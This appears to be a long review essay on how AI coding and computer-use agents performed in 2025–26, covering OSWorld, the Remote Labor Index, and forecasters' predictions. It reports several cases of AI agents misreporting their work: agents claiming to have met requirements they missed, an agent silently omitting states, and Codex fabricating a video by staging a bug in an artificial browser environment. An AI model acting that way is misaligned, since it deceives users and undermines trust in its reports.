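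Less than a year earlier, Devin had been hard to justify at $500 a month, so this growth is good evidence that agents had become more attractive to programmers. It is weaker evidence that agents saved them time. Most developers in the first METR trial who had started using Cursor kept using it, and some said that working with AI took less effort even if it was not faster, which a person might reasonably pay for. Developers in the trial also mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's survey of its own technical staff, cited by AI Futures Project, in which the median answer was that AI doubled their coding productivity.

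## 2025: how computer-use agents improved

On tests, computer-use agents improved even faster than coding agents in 2025. The best score on OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a real desktop, rose from 24.5 percent in late 2024 to 72.6 percent a year later. But the computer-use agents people could buy still got stuck on ordinary websites, and the best agent in a test of real freelance projects completed only 2.5 percent of them.

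### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent runs in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, but it usually works from pictures instead of text. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as `click(300, 540)`, which clicks 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The scaffold performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. The agent stops when the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or when it reaches its step limit.

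The model can misread the screen, miss a button by a few pixels or act before a page has loaded, and it may not notice the mistake. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fails to click a Save button but carries on as though it had saved the file. A missed click may leave the screen unchanged, whereas a failed terminal command usually returns an error message.

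Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a task takes 20 steps, the chance of getting every step right is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 82 percent.

Agents that notice their mistakes can do better, because one wrong click need not ruin the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent on OSWorld with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9 percent with a limit of 100, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results. Most of the tasks need fewer than ten steps, so the model probably used many of the extra steps to recover from mistakes.

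### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks collected from sources such as forums and tutorials. Researchers usually run 361 of them, because the other eight need a Google Drive login. Each task starts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after every attempt. In one task, the agent has to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, and in another it has to fill the background of an image with green.

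When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the computer. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any are left in the browser. It doesn't matter how the agent deleted them. About 8 percent of the tasks are impossible, and the agent passes these by recognising that they can't be done.

Xie and colleagues also gave the tasks to computer science students, who completed 72.36 percent of them, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. The students had basic computer skills but had not used the software before, so someone who edits spreadsheets every day would probably do better. The best model in April 2024, GPT-4, completed 12.24 percent when given a text description of what was on the screen. No model scored above 5.8 percent from screenshots alone.

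In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong research group that made the benchmark, replaced it with a corrected version. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some tasks used websites that had changed their layout or started to block automated visitors. Others were ambiguous or had scripts that rejected correct answers. One required double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document but didn't make clear whether the blank line between them counted.

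These corrections make it harder to compare scores from before and after July, because fixing an unfair task can raise an agent's score even if the agent hasn't improved. The human baseline comes from the original version, and people would probably score higher on the corrected tasks.

### From 24.5 to 72.6 percent

Epoch AI puts the best score in late 2024 at 24.5 percent. The scores below are from the corrected version, and the dates are from Yutori's table.

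| Date | System | Score | Attempts at each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 1 |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | 10 |
| December 2025 | UiPath Screen Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.1% | 1 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6% | 10 |

CoACT-1, Agent S3 and UiPath Screen Agent are scaffolds around other companies' models. A good scaffold could greatly improve a model's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 23 percent by itself in July, but 51 percent with Jedi, a small model specialised in finding the right place to click. This suggests that o3 could often work out what to do but could not aim the mouse accurately.

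The 72.6 percent came from ten attempts at each task, five with GPT-5 and five with Claude Opus 4.5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare the screenshots before and after each action and describe what had changed. GPT-5 then read the ten descriptions and chose the best attempt, which was the only one scored. With GPT-5 alone, the same scaffold averaged 62.6 percent on single attempts and scored 69.9 percent when choosing from ten.

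Choosing from ten attempts is a fair way to get a better result, but it hides how inconsistent the agent was. On 159 of the 361 tasks (44 percent), GPT-5 succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a user who let it try once could not have known which result to expect.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe their best score, 72.6 percent, as surpassing the human score of 72.36 percent. The difference is less than one task out of 361, and the students had taken the uncorrected test. The agent was also slower than the students, with a single GPT-5 attempt taking a median of about ten minutes and costing an average of $0.72.

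The best single-attempt score at the end of the year was 67.1 percent, still far above 24.5. Three Claude models took the corrected test under the same 100-step limit, so their scores are easier to compare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 35.6 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, scored 62.9 percent. The July corrections can't explain that rise of 27 points in seven months. XLANG Lab continued to edit some tasks after July, but those edits are unlikely to account for much of the rise.

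### Short tasks and shortcuts

A high score on OSWorld is weak evidence that an agent can complete long jobs. Epoch AI inspected every task and found that most were simple, typically a small part of a larger activity. The median task takes six steps, and only about 12 percent take more than 20. At 95 percent reliability per step, an agent would complete a six-step task 74 percent of the time and a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. One of the few long tasks, grading a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 steps.

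Agents can also do much of the test with little or no clicking. According to Epoch AI, about 15 percent of the tasks need only a terminal, and in about 30 percent more, an agent can replace most of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, it can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the value above by writing a program that edits the file. A better score can therefore come from better programming as well as better use of the mouse, though a user who only wants a finished spreadsheet may not care.

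About 10 percent of the tasks have serious errors, and about 10 percent depend on live websites. In one live-website task, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend on TripAdvisor. The grading script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make every correct answer fail. Other scripts are too lenient. When a user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, the agent can pass by shrinking the page until it is unreadable.

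Epoch AI still concluded that much of the increase reflected a real improvement in computer use. The problems make small differences between systems hard to interpret but are too minor to explain a rise of more than 40 points.

By July 2026 the best score on the corrected test was 90.2 percent. XLANG Lab had also made a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0*, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. This version can give credit for part of a task. With partial credit, an agent that meets nine of ten equally weighted requirements on every task would score 90 percent without finishing any of them.

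### Operator and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released two computer-use agents in 2025, Operator in January and ChatGPT Agent in July. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested Operator and five other agents on live websites that spring.

Some developers had reported success rates close to 90 percent on an older web test, WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues suspected the test was too easy. They built a crude agent that could only type a query into Google and open one of the results, and it solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. They then compiled 300 harder tasks on 136 popular websites, and at least two people judged every attempt. They started each agent on the right website and instructed it not to use Google.

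| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 with computer use | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 with computer use | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Three of the newer agents were no better than SeeAct, which dated from early 2024 and was already more than a year old, and this is the illusion the paper's title refers to. But the best agents completed about twice as many tasks as SeeAct, so the results are also evidence of real progress.

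Operator did much better on short tasks than on long ones. It completed 83.1 percent of the tasks that took a person five steps or fewer. Its most common mistakes, 57.7 percent of the total, involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or date. It often went back to check its work and could correct a missing filter, but this made it slow. On successful tasks it took on average 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes.

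Ordinary users probably had a harder time, because Xue and colleagues had left out websites with strong protection against bots.

Other agents still scored poorly on the same test that autumn. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best of 22 combinations of scaffold and model, SeeAct with GPT-5, scored 42.3 percent and cost $171 for the whole test. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40 percent and cost $1,577, or more than $5 per task. These runs did not include Operator, so they do not show whether OpenAI's agents had improved.

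In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the writer Cal Newport describes how ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. One failure, like one successful demo, is weak evidence of an agent's success rate, but this one resembles the trouble with filters that Xue and colleagues found in Operator. Newport also observes that no equivalent of Claude Code appeared for other kinds of work.

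These products scored well below the top results on OSWorld. When XLANG Lab tested the model behind Operator in July, the model scored about 31 percent, roughly half of what CoACT-1 scored a week later. A reader who saw a 60 percent score in a table and then tried Operator was using a much weaker system than the one that had earned that score.

### The Remote Labor Index

A much harder test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October 2025. It uses 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, though some cost more than $10,000.

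The agent receives the original brief and any files that came with it, and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's version. The project counts as completed if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. In the first tests, the evaluators agreed about 94 percent of the time.

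The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six. These were mostly cheap projects, for which freelancers had earned $1,720 of the $143,991 total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1 percent and ChatGPT Agent 1.3 percent.

Many of the failures were obvious. About 36 percent of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18 percent contained corrupted files. Other failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a video game, logos and interactive charts.

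The index tests more than computer use. An agent can operate the software perfectly and still fail because it draws badly, and some agents worked entirely from the command line. The index also leaves out jobs that require talking to the client. Even so, almost nobody could have handed an agent a whole project in 2025, and the index is a better guide to that than OSWorld.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model had completed 41.3 percent of the projects, compared with 17.9 to 21.3 percent for three other models. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half of the projects, but a client could reasonably let it try.

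### Why computer use lagged behind coding

One reason is that many computer tasks are too short to be worth delegating. As with Devin, delegating saves time only if writing the request and checking the result take less than the success rate multiplied by the length of the job. The median OSWorld task took the students 112 seconds, so at a success rate of 67 percent the limit would be about 75 seconds. For a two-hour programming job at the same success rate, it would be 80 minutes. A computer-use agent could save more time on longer tasks, but it usually failed at those.

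A computer-use agent's work is also harder to check than a coding agent's. A programmer can run a project's tests and see which lines the agent changed. Someone who asks an agent to find a rental car has to go back to the website and check that the dates, price and location are right. Reading the agent's own summary isn't enough, because Xue and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have met requirements they had missed.

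The difficulty of checking results also affects reinforcement learning. Software projects often come with tests, but Xie and colleagues had to write their own checks for OSWorld, which took about two hours per task. The whole benchmark took about 1,800 hours to build, and outside users still found hundreds of problems. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected. A company that wants to train an agent on thousands of desktop tasks faces the same work on a larger scale.

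A computer-use agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo than those of a coding agent, which can work on a copy of a project that the programmer can throw away. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues could make ten attempts at a task because each began on a fresh virtual machine. They warn that repeated attempts may not work with email, cloud storage or a shopping cart, where one attempt can interfere with another. Ten attempts at booking a flight, for example, could produce ten bookings. The method behind the year's highest score was therefore unsuitable for many chores that people might want to give an agent.

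Improvements in coding did not always carry over to using graphical interfaces. When Mazeika and colleagues gave GPT-5 a command line, it completed 1.7 percent of the freelance projects, compared with 0.8 percent when it used the mouse and keyboard. The difference is only about two projects, so it could be chance, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on OSWorld than those that could only point and click.

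## What forecasters and commentators expected of agents in 2025, and what happened

People who forecast agents' test scores for 2025 overestimated coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated computer-use agents on OSWorld. Most commentators gave no numbers, so their statements are harder to grade. Executives at AI companies promised too much, and the sceptics were largely right that nobody could rely on a general-purpose agent in 2025, though some did not foresee how readily programmers would pay for coding agents.

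### The AI Digest survey

In the winter of 2024–25, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people on where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
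| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning an old language model. The starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

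The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Some respondents argued that companies would train their models specifically for this test, and that scores usually climb fast once a model solves most of a benchmark. Faults in the test may have held scores down, though Epoch AI doubts that they explain the error.

The OSWorld forecast was 12.6 points below the actual result of 72.6 percent, but that result came from choosing the best of ten attempts. The top single-attempt score, 67.1 percent, was only seven points above the forecast. XLANG Lab had also changed most of the tasks in July, so the respondents were forecasting results on a somewhat different test. The respondents still underrated computer-use agents. Those with low forecasts tended to think that the tasks required a good understanding of images, and few people knew then that an agent could do much of the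 test by typing commands.

Among the tests, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Many respondents who explained their forecasts had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would publish rather than what agents could do. Cotra, who took the same survey, notes that the final score means 32 of the 39 tasks were solved.

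Just over a third of the respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. If they had judged their uncertainty perfectly, about 80 percent of the ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 86 percent for OSWorld, so neither result should have surprised them much. It was 70 percent for Cybench and 58 percent for revenue.

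The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion, but tripling that would still have given only $19.2 billion.

Revenue is a poor measure of demand for agents, however, because most of the companies' customers could have been paying for chatbots. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at $1 billion in early December 2025, about 3 percent of the $30.4 billion total. Other agents also brought in revenue, but someone could have predicted the demand for agents correctly and still been far off on the total.

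Cotra finished third in the survey and made similar errors. She forecast too much progress on nearly every benchmark and too little revenue, about $17 billion. She pointed out that AI forecasters are commonly thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

Few sceptics took the survey, so it is little use for judging their forecasts. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Respondents who expected this after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

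The survey also covered FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and some respondents may have trusted OpenAI's claims about its o3 model slightly too much. The median forecast made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10 percent above it. OpenAI had reported a score of roughly 25 percent for o3 from its own testing, but the highest score Epoch AI later measured for the model was 18.7 percent.

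### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The group expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5 percent, and in November Claude Opus 4.5 still fell short of 85 percent.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged the results within each category before averaging across categories. A plain average of all 15 results gives 75 percent.

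The result for time horizons depends just as much on the method. The group found that the length of coding task an agent completes 80 percent of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in its forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. The model was close, but a reader who relied on the graph would have expected faster growth than occurred.

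AI 2027 also predicted that agents in mid-2025 would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". It expected companies to advertise personal assistants that could order a burrito, few people to use them, and coding agents to start changing programmers' work. These predictions all fit what happened with ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. The group behind the scenario graded itself, and vague descriptions are easier to get right than scores, but it had published the predictions in advance. The group expected superhuman AI within a few years and still predicted that agents would disappoint most users in 2025.

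*Updates about LLM agency*, a December 2025 post by a writer known on LessWrong as a sceptic about language models, points out that *AI 2027* had been wrong about SWE-bench. But he also admits that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete longer tasks than he had expected, and says he increasingly trusts METR's trend to continue for a while.

### Superforecasters, experts and economists

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, economists, other specialists, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Few of its questions so far have been about agents, but the answers show how well more cautious forecasters did.

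In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with results on three question-answering tests and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance.

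These forecasters badly underrated AI, but none of the four measures tested agents. They made their forecasts before Google's Gemini video and Devin's launch, so those demos cannot explain the error. Across all 38 questions that had an answer by then, including many about climate and energy, the individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

A later panel also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent.

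This is a large miss, but the test had only 15 problems. A reader commented below the results that the best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together the earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that any AI had solved. Even so, the median expert had expected the best model to solve about two of the 15 a year later. The problems test code writing, and a model can score well on them without being a good agent.

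In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's 80 percent time horizon, a measure of AI agents' abilities. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

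These forecasts are roughly what METR's older trend would have given. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. At the faster 2025 rate of one doubling every 135 days, it would have reached about 5.6 hours. The median expert expected progress to continue, but more slowly than it had in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes the panel, found that economists, computer scientists, people in industry and policy specialists did not differ systematically in their views on AI.

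Economists were much too optimistic on one measure that did resolve in 2025. Becker and colleagues gave them a detailed description of METR's first trial and offered up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The economists still expected AI to save a lot of time, as did machine-learning researchers, but AI slowed the programmers down. Some of the programmers used an agent and others used simpler tools, so the result does not measure agents alone.

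### What company executives promised

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". According to Newport, Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, said soon afterwards that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

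Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce, so almost no result could prove him wrong. Coding agents arguably did join the workforce, since companies were paying for them and giving them real tasks. The claim about output is easier to test. METR's first trial found a slowdown early in the year, and its second was inconclusive for the rest of the year. By the end of 2025, there was little good evidence that agents had materially changed companies' output.

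Weil's examples were more specific, and OpenAI released products that attempted them. But Operator's most common mistakes in Xue and colleagues' test involved details such as prices and dates, which have to be right when booking a hotel room. ChatGPT started to act for its users, as Weil had said it would, but they could not rely on it to act correctly.

### Willison's half-right prediction

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, predicted instead that agents were not going to happen. He shared this forecast on 10 January 2025 in *My AI/LLM predictions for the next 1, 3 and 6 years*, along with others he had prepared for the podcast Oxide and Friends.

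His year-end review gives his reasons for that forecast. He doubted that anyone would solve what he calls gullibility, the tendency of language models to believe whatever they read, including instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. He also thought that replacing employees with language models was still "laughable science fiction". Throughout 2024 he had heard constant talk about agents but seen hardly any that worked.

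On 31 December Willison called himself "half right". Nobody had built an assistant that could do anything a user asked, but coding and web search agents had become "extraordinarily useful" to him. A search agent could spend 15 minutes or more collecting sources for a detailed report, and by the end of the year newer products could give comparable results much faster. He was also surprised that a command-line tool could bring in $1 billion a year, since many people find the command line forbidding.

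Willison's grade for himself depends partly on what "agent" meant. He adopted his broad definition, which Claude Code clearly meets, only in September. If he had graded himself on whether agents replaced staff, he could have claimed to be entirely right.

Willison also identified a real weakness but wrongly assumed that people would wait for a solution. Agents were still gullible at the end of 2025, but programmers used them anyway, and some ran them on a separate computer where an attack could do less damage. Willison himself often let agents act without asking his permission, although he knew it was risky. He judged his record more harshly in early January 2026, writing in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* that he "did very badly", but he was referring to all his forecasts, not just the one about agents.

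### Marcus's predictions

Gary Marcus, a writer and entrepreneur, is one of the best-known critics of language models. On New Year's Day 2025, he sorted his forecasts for the year by confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025). He predicted with high confidence that agents would be hyped endlessly all year but would be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses.

The first half was clearly right. The second half has no threshold for "reliable", but GPT-5's inconsistent results on OSWorld and METR's tasks support it under most reasonable definitions.

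The exception for narrow use cases is a bigger problem for grading the forecast. Marcus could count programming as narrow because it is one occupation among many, but it includes a huge range of work. If programming counts as narrow, coding agents could have become perfectly reliable in 2025 without making the prediction false.

Marcus's later judgement is easier to dispute. Around the start of August, he wrote in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) that no agent he knew of was reliable outside very narrow uses. He contrasted this with a January claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that in 2025 AI would be able to do the work of a PhD student or an early-career professional.

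Some of Marcus's evidence was good. Agents had failed up to 70 percent of the time on some tasks in a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that simulates a company. The company Penrose had tested AI models on tracking account balances over a year, using real data, and found that their mistakes accumulated. A large security test had found that 1.45 percent of attacks succeeded against even the best-protected agent, which is a serious problem for software with access to somebody's bank account.

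These results justify keeping agents away from a company's accounts, but they are weaker evidence that agents in general are a dud. Marcus mentions coding agents mainly to warn that they produce repetitive code that is hard to debug. He predicted that people would one day see current agents' failure to produce "much of lasting value" as a sign of a massive mistake. Yet within about a month, Anthropic reported that Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and programmers would probably not have paid that much for a tool they found useless.

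An unreliable agent can still be worth using if its user can check the work easily, as programmers often can. Marcus was right about reliability but underestimated how useful coding agents already were. He expected agents to become enormously useful eventually, but doubted that language models could be the basis for them.

At the end of the year, Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, including the one about agents. Several were safe predictions, such as that copyright lawsuits over AI would continue and that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce, so the high score is less impressive than it sounds.

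### Karpathy and Newport

When Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would need a decade, he mainly meant agents that could work like employees. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) reports that he also considered the hype around coding agents exaggerated at that point. Wenzel writes in *Latent Self-Expression* that Karpathy had found the agents "not net useful" for nanochat, a small chatbot system he was building, because they kept reverting to conventional approaches where his design differed.

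There is little reason to doubt Karpathy's account of his own experience. Answer.AI had similar trouble when it asked Devin to work with its unusual in-house software, and METR's first trial found that AI slowed experts down most on work they knew well. But nanochat is a poor guide to how agents did on conventional projects. METR's second trial, which was running at the time, could not establish whether AI tools saved programmers time on average, so it doesn't show whether his complaint applied more broadly. Three months later, he described a sudden improvement.

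In January 2026, Cal Newport reviewed the promises that Altman, Weil and Benioff had made for 2025 and wrote that "none of that ended up happening". He argued that products such as ChatGPT Agent were nowhere near ready to take over major parts of people's jobs, and that nobody knew how to build the digital employees the industry had promised. The Remote Labor Index strongly supports him on this point, since the best agent it tested completed only 2.5 percent of the projects.

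Newport exempted programming and praised Claude Code and Codex, but he got the dates wrong. He wrote that these agents had become good at programming "in previous years", which gave the industry reason for optimism at the start of 2025. Anthropic did not preview Claude Code until February 2025, and OpenAI released its command-line version of Codex that April. In January 2025 the most prominent coding agent on sale was Devin, which had failed most of the jobs in two outside trials.

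This mistake changes Newport's verdict on 2025, because he treated the success of coding agents as something the industry already had at the start of the year, and then found that agents achieved little during it. If that success is counted as part of 2025, agents became useful that year to many programmers but not to most other workers. Willison's experience with search suggests that agents were also useful for some work besides programming.

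### Programmers' trust in AI

In the 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 60 percent had a favourable view of AI tools, down from 70 percent, and 46 percent did not trust the tools' output. The most common frustration, which 66 percent reported, was answers that were "almost right but not quite". Dubach cites the survey in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*.

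This kind of distrust is not the same as underrating agents. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing fixes that METR showed them, so a programmer who expected agents' code to look right but still need work was correct. The survey figures also cover AI tools in general, including chatbots and autocomplete, so they do not show what programmers thought of agents specifically.

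Programmers could distrust the output and still want the tools. When METR ran its second trial, so many developers objected to working without AI that it distorted the results. One compared doing too much work the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This suggests that falling approval in a survey is weak evidence that programmers were dismissing agents, though it does not prove that AI made them faster.

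### Too low or too high, by measure

The table sorts the forecasts and verdicts by subject, because the same person could be too low on one measure and close on another. Statements without numbers are harder to place, and the last two rows involve more judgement than the others.

| Measure | Too low | Close | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | – | – | AI Digest median, AI Futures Project |
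| OSWorld | AI Digest median | – | – |
| Cybench | AI Digest median | – | – |
| RE-Bench | – | AI Digest median | – |
| Length of coding tasks | *Updates about LLM agency* | AI Futures Project's model | AI Futures Project's published graph |
| Time saved in METR's first trial | – | – | Economists, machine-learning researchers, the programmers |
| Usefulness of coding agents, judged by sales | Willison, Marcus | – | – |
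| Reliability of general-purpose agents | – | Willison, Marcus, Newport, AI Futures Project | Weil |

The clearest numerical cases of underrating come from the AI Digest survey, whose respondents mostly expected rapid progress. These cases do not show that enthusiasts underrated agents more than sceptics did, because sceptics usually wrote about reliability or hype and seldom predicted a score that could be compared with the result. Someone could have predicted the OSWorld result exactly and still agreed with Marcus and Newport that agents were unreliable.

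Whether a statement was right depends on its date as much as on the measure used. Willison wrote in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (8 January 2026) that people who said language models produced bad code had been entirely correct in 2023 and for most of 2024. He thought that this stopped being true in 2025, but that anyone who still held the view that year "could be forgiven".

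## December 2025 to December 2026: sceptics revise, and new demos are disputed

Around the end of 2025, many programmers who had doubted coding agents started to use them for most of their work. Nearly all of them said their own experience with newer products had changed their minds. Some went back to writing code by hand within months, and other sceptics never switched. AI companies still announced feats that sounded better than they were, but some now published the resulting code, so outsiders could run it.

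### Karpathy's December

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy said of agents, "They just don't work." In a late December post, reproduced in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026), he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times as powerful if he learned to combine the tools of the past year, and blamed himself for not having managed it.

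In November Karpathy was still writing about 80 percent of his code by hand, and in December he left about 80 percent to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He called this the biggest change in how he worked in roughly two decades. He still found faults with the models, which made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". For him the main benefit was being able to take on projects that had not been worth the effort before, more than doing his usual work faster.

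By February he was blunter. "Coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since," he wrote in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The change was less sudden than this suggests, since Claude Code already had plenty of paying customers by September 2025, and some experienced programmers had switched to it that summer.

A gradual improvement can still feel sudden to one person. Suppose a programmer can do a job in an hour, or can spend 40 minutes briefing an agent and checking its work, but must then do the whole job if the agent fails. At a success rate of 60 percent, using the agent takes four minutes longer on average than doing the job alone, and at 75 percent it takes five minutes less. A programmer who notices the difference will sensibly start handing over most jobs of that kind at once.

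Karpathy's trust kept growing. In a 2026 interview, he said he could not remember the last time he had corrected the agent, according to Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. He urged people who had based their view of AI on something like ChatGPT to look again at what had been possible since December.

That November, Karpathy spent seven hours with Claude Code building a map of the United States from the public data of 31 federal agencies. O'Shei (2026) recounts in *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift* that the agent wrote 45,000 lines of code and left out a few states and territories without telling him. He would have had to read more than 100 lines a minute to get through all of that code in seven hours. He could see that some states were missing, but wrong figures for a county would be much harder to spot.

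### Engineers who changed their minds

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, switched about six months before Karpathy. By June 2025 he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off", and wrote that he would not have believed this half a year earlier. That December, Ronacher (2025) looked back on the year he stopped programming the way he had before.

Roland Dreier, a long-time contributor to the Linux kernel, said his use of AI changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Before that, he had used it for autocomplete and the occasional question. In Ars Technica's *Developers say AI coding tools work—and that's precisely what worries them*, he said he now expected to tell an agent to debug a failing test and have it work. He estimated a tenfold speedup on some complex jobs, but that is an impression, and the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged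 their own speed. His account of which jobs he hands over is more reliable than his estimate of the time saved. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, a programmer made the more modest claim that agents helped with about 20 percent of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60 percent some months later.

Dan Luu's change of mind about AI agents began with a faked video. In mid-2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers it named a plausible one, so Luu asked for a video as proof. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that he then tried it by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure.

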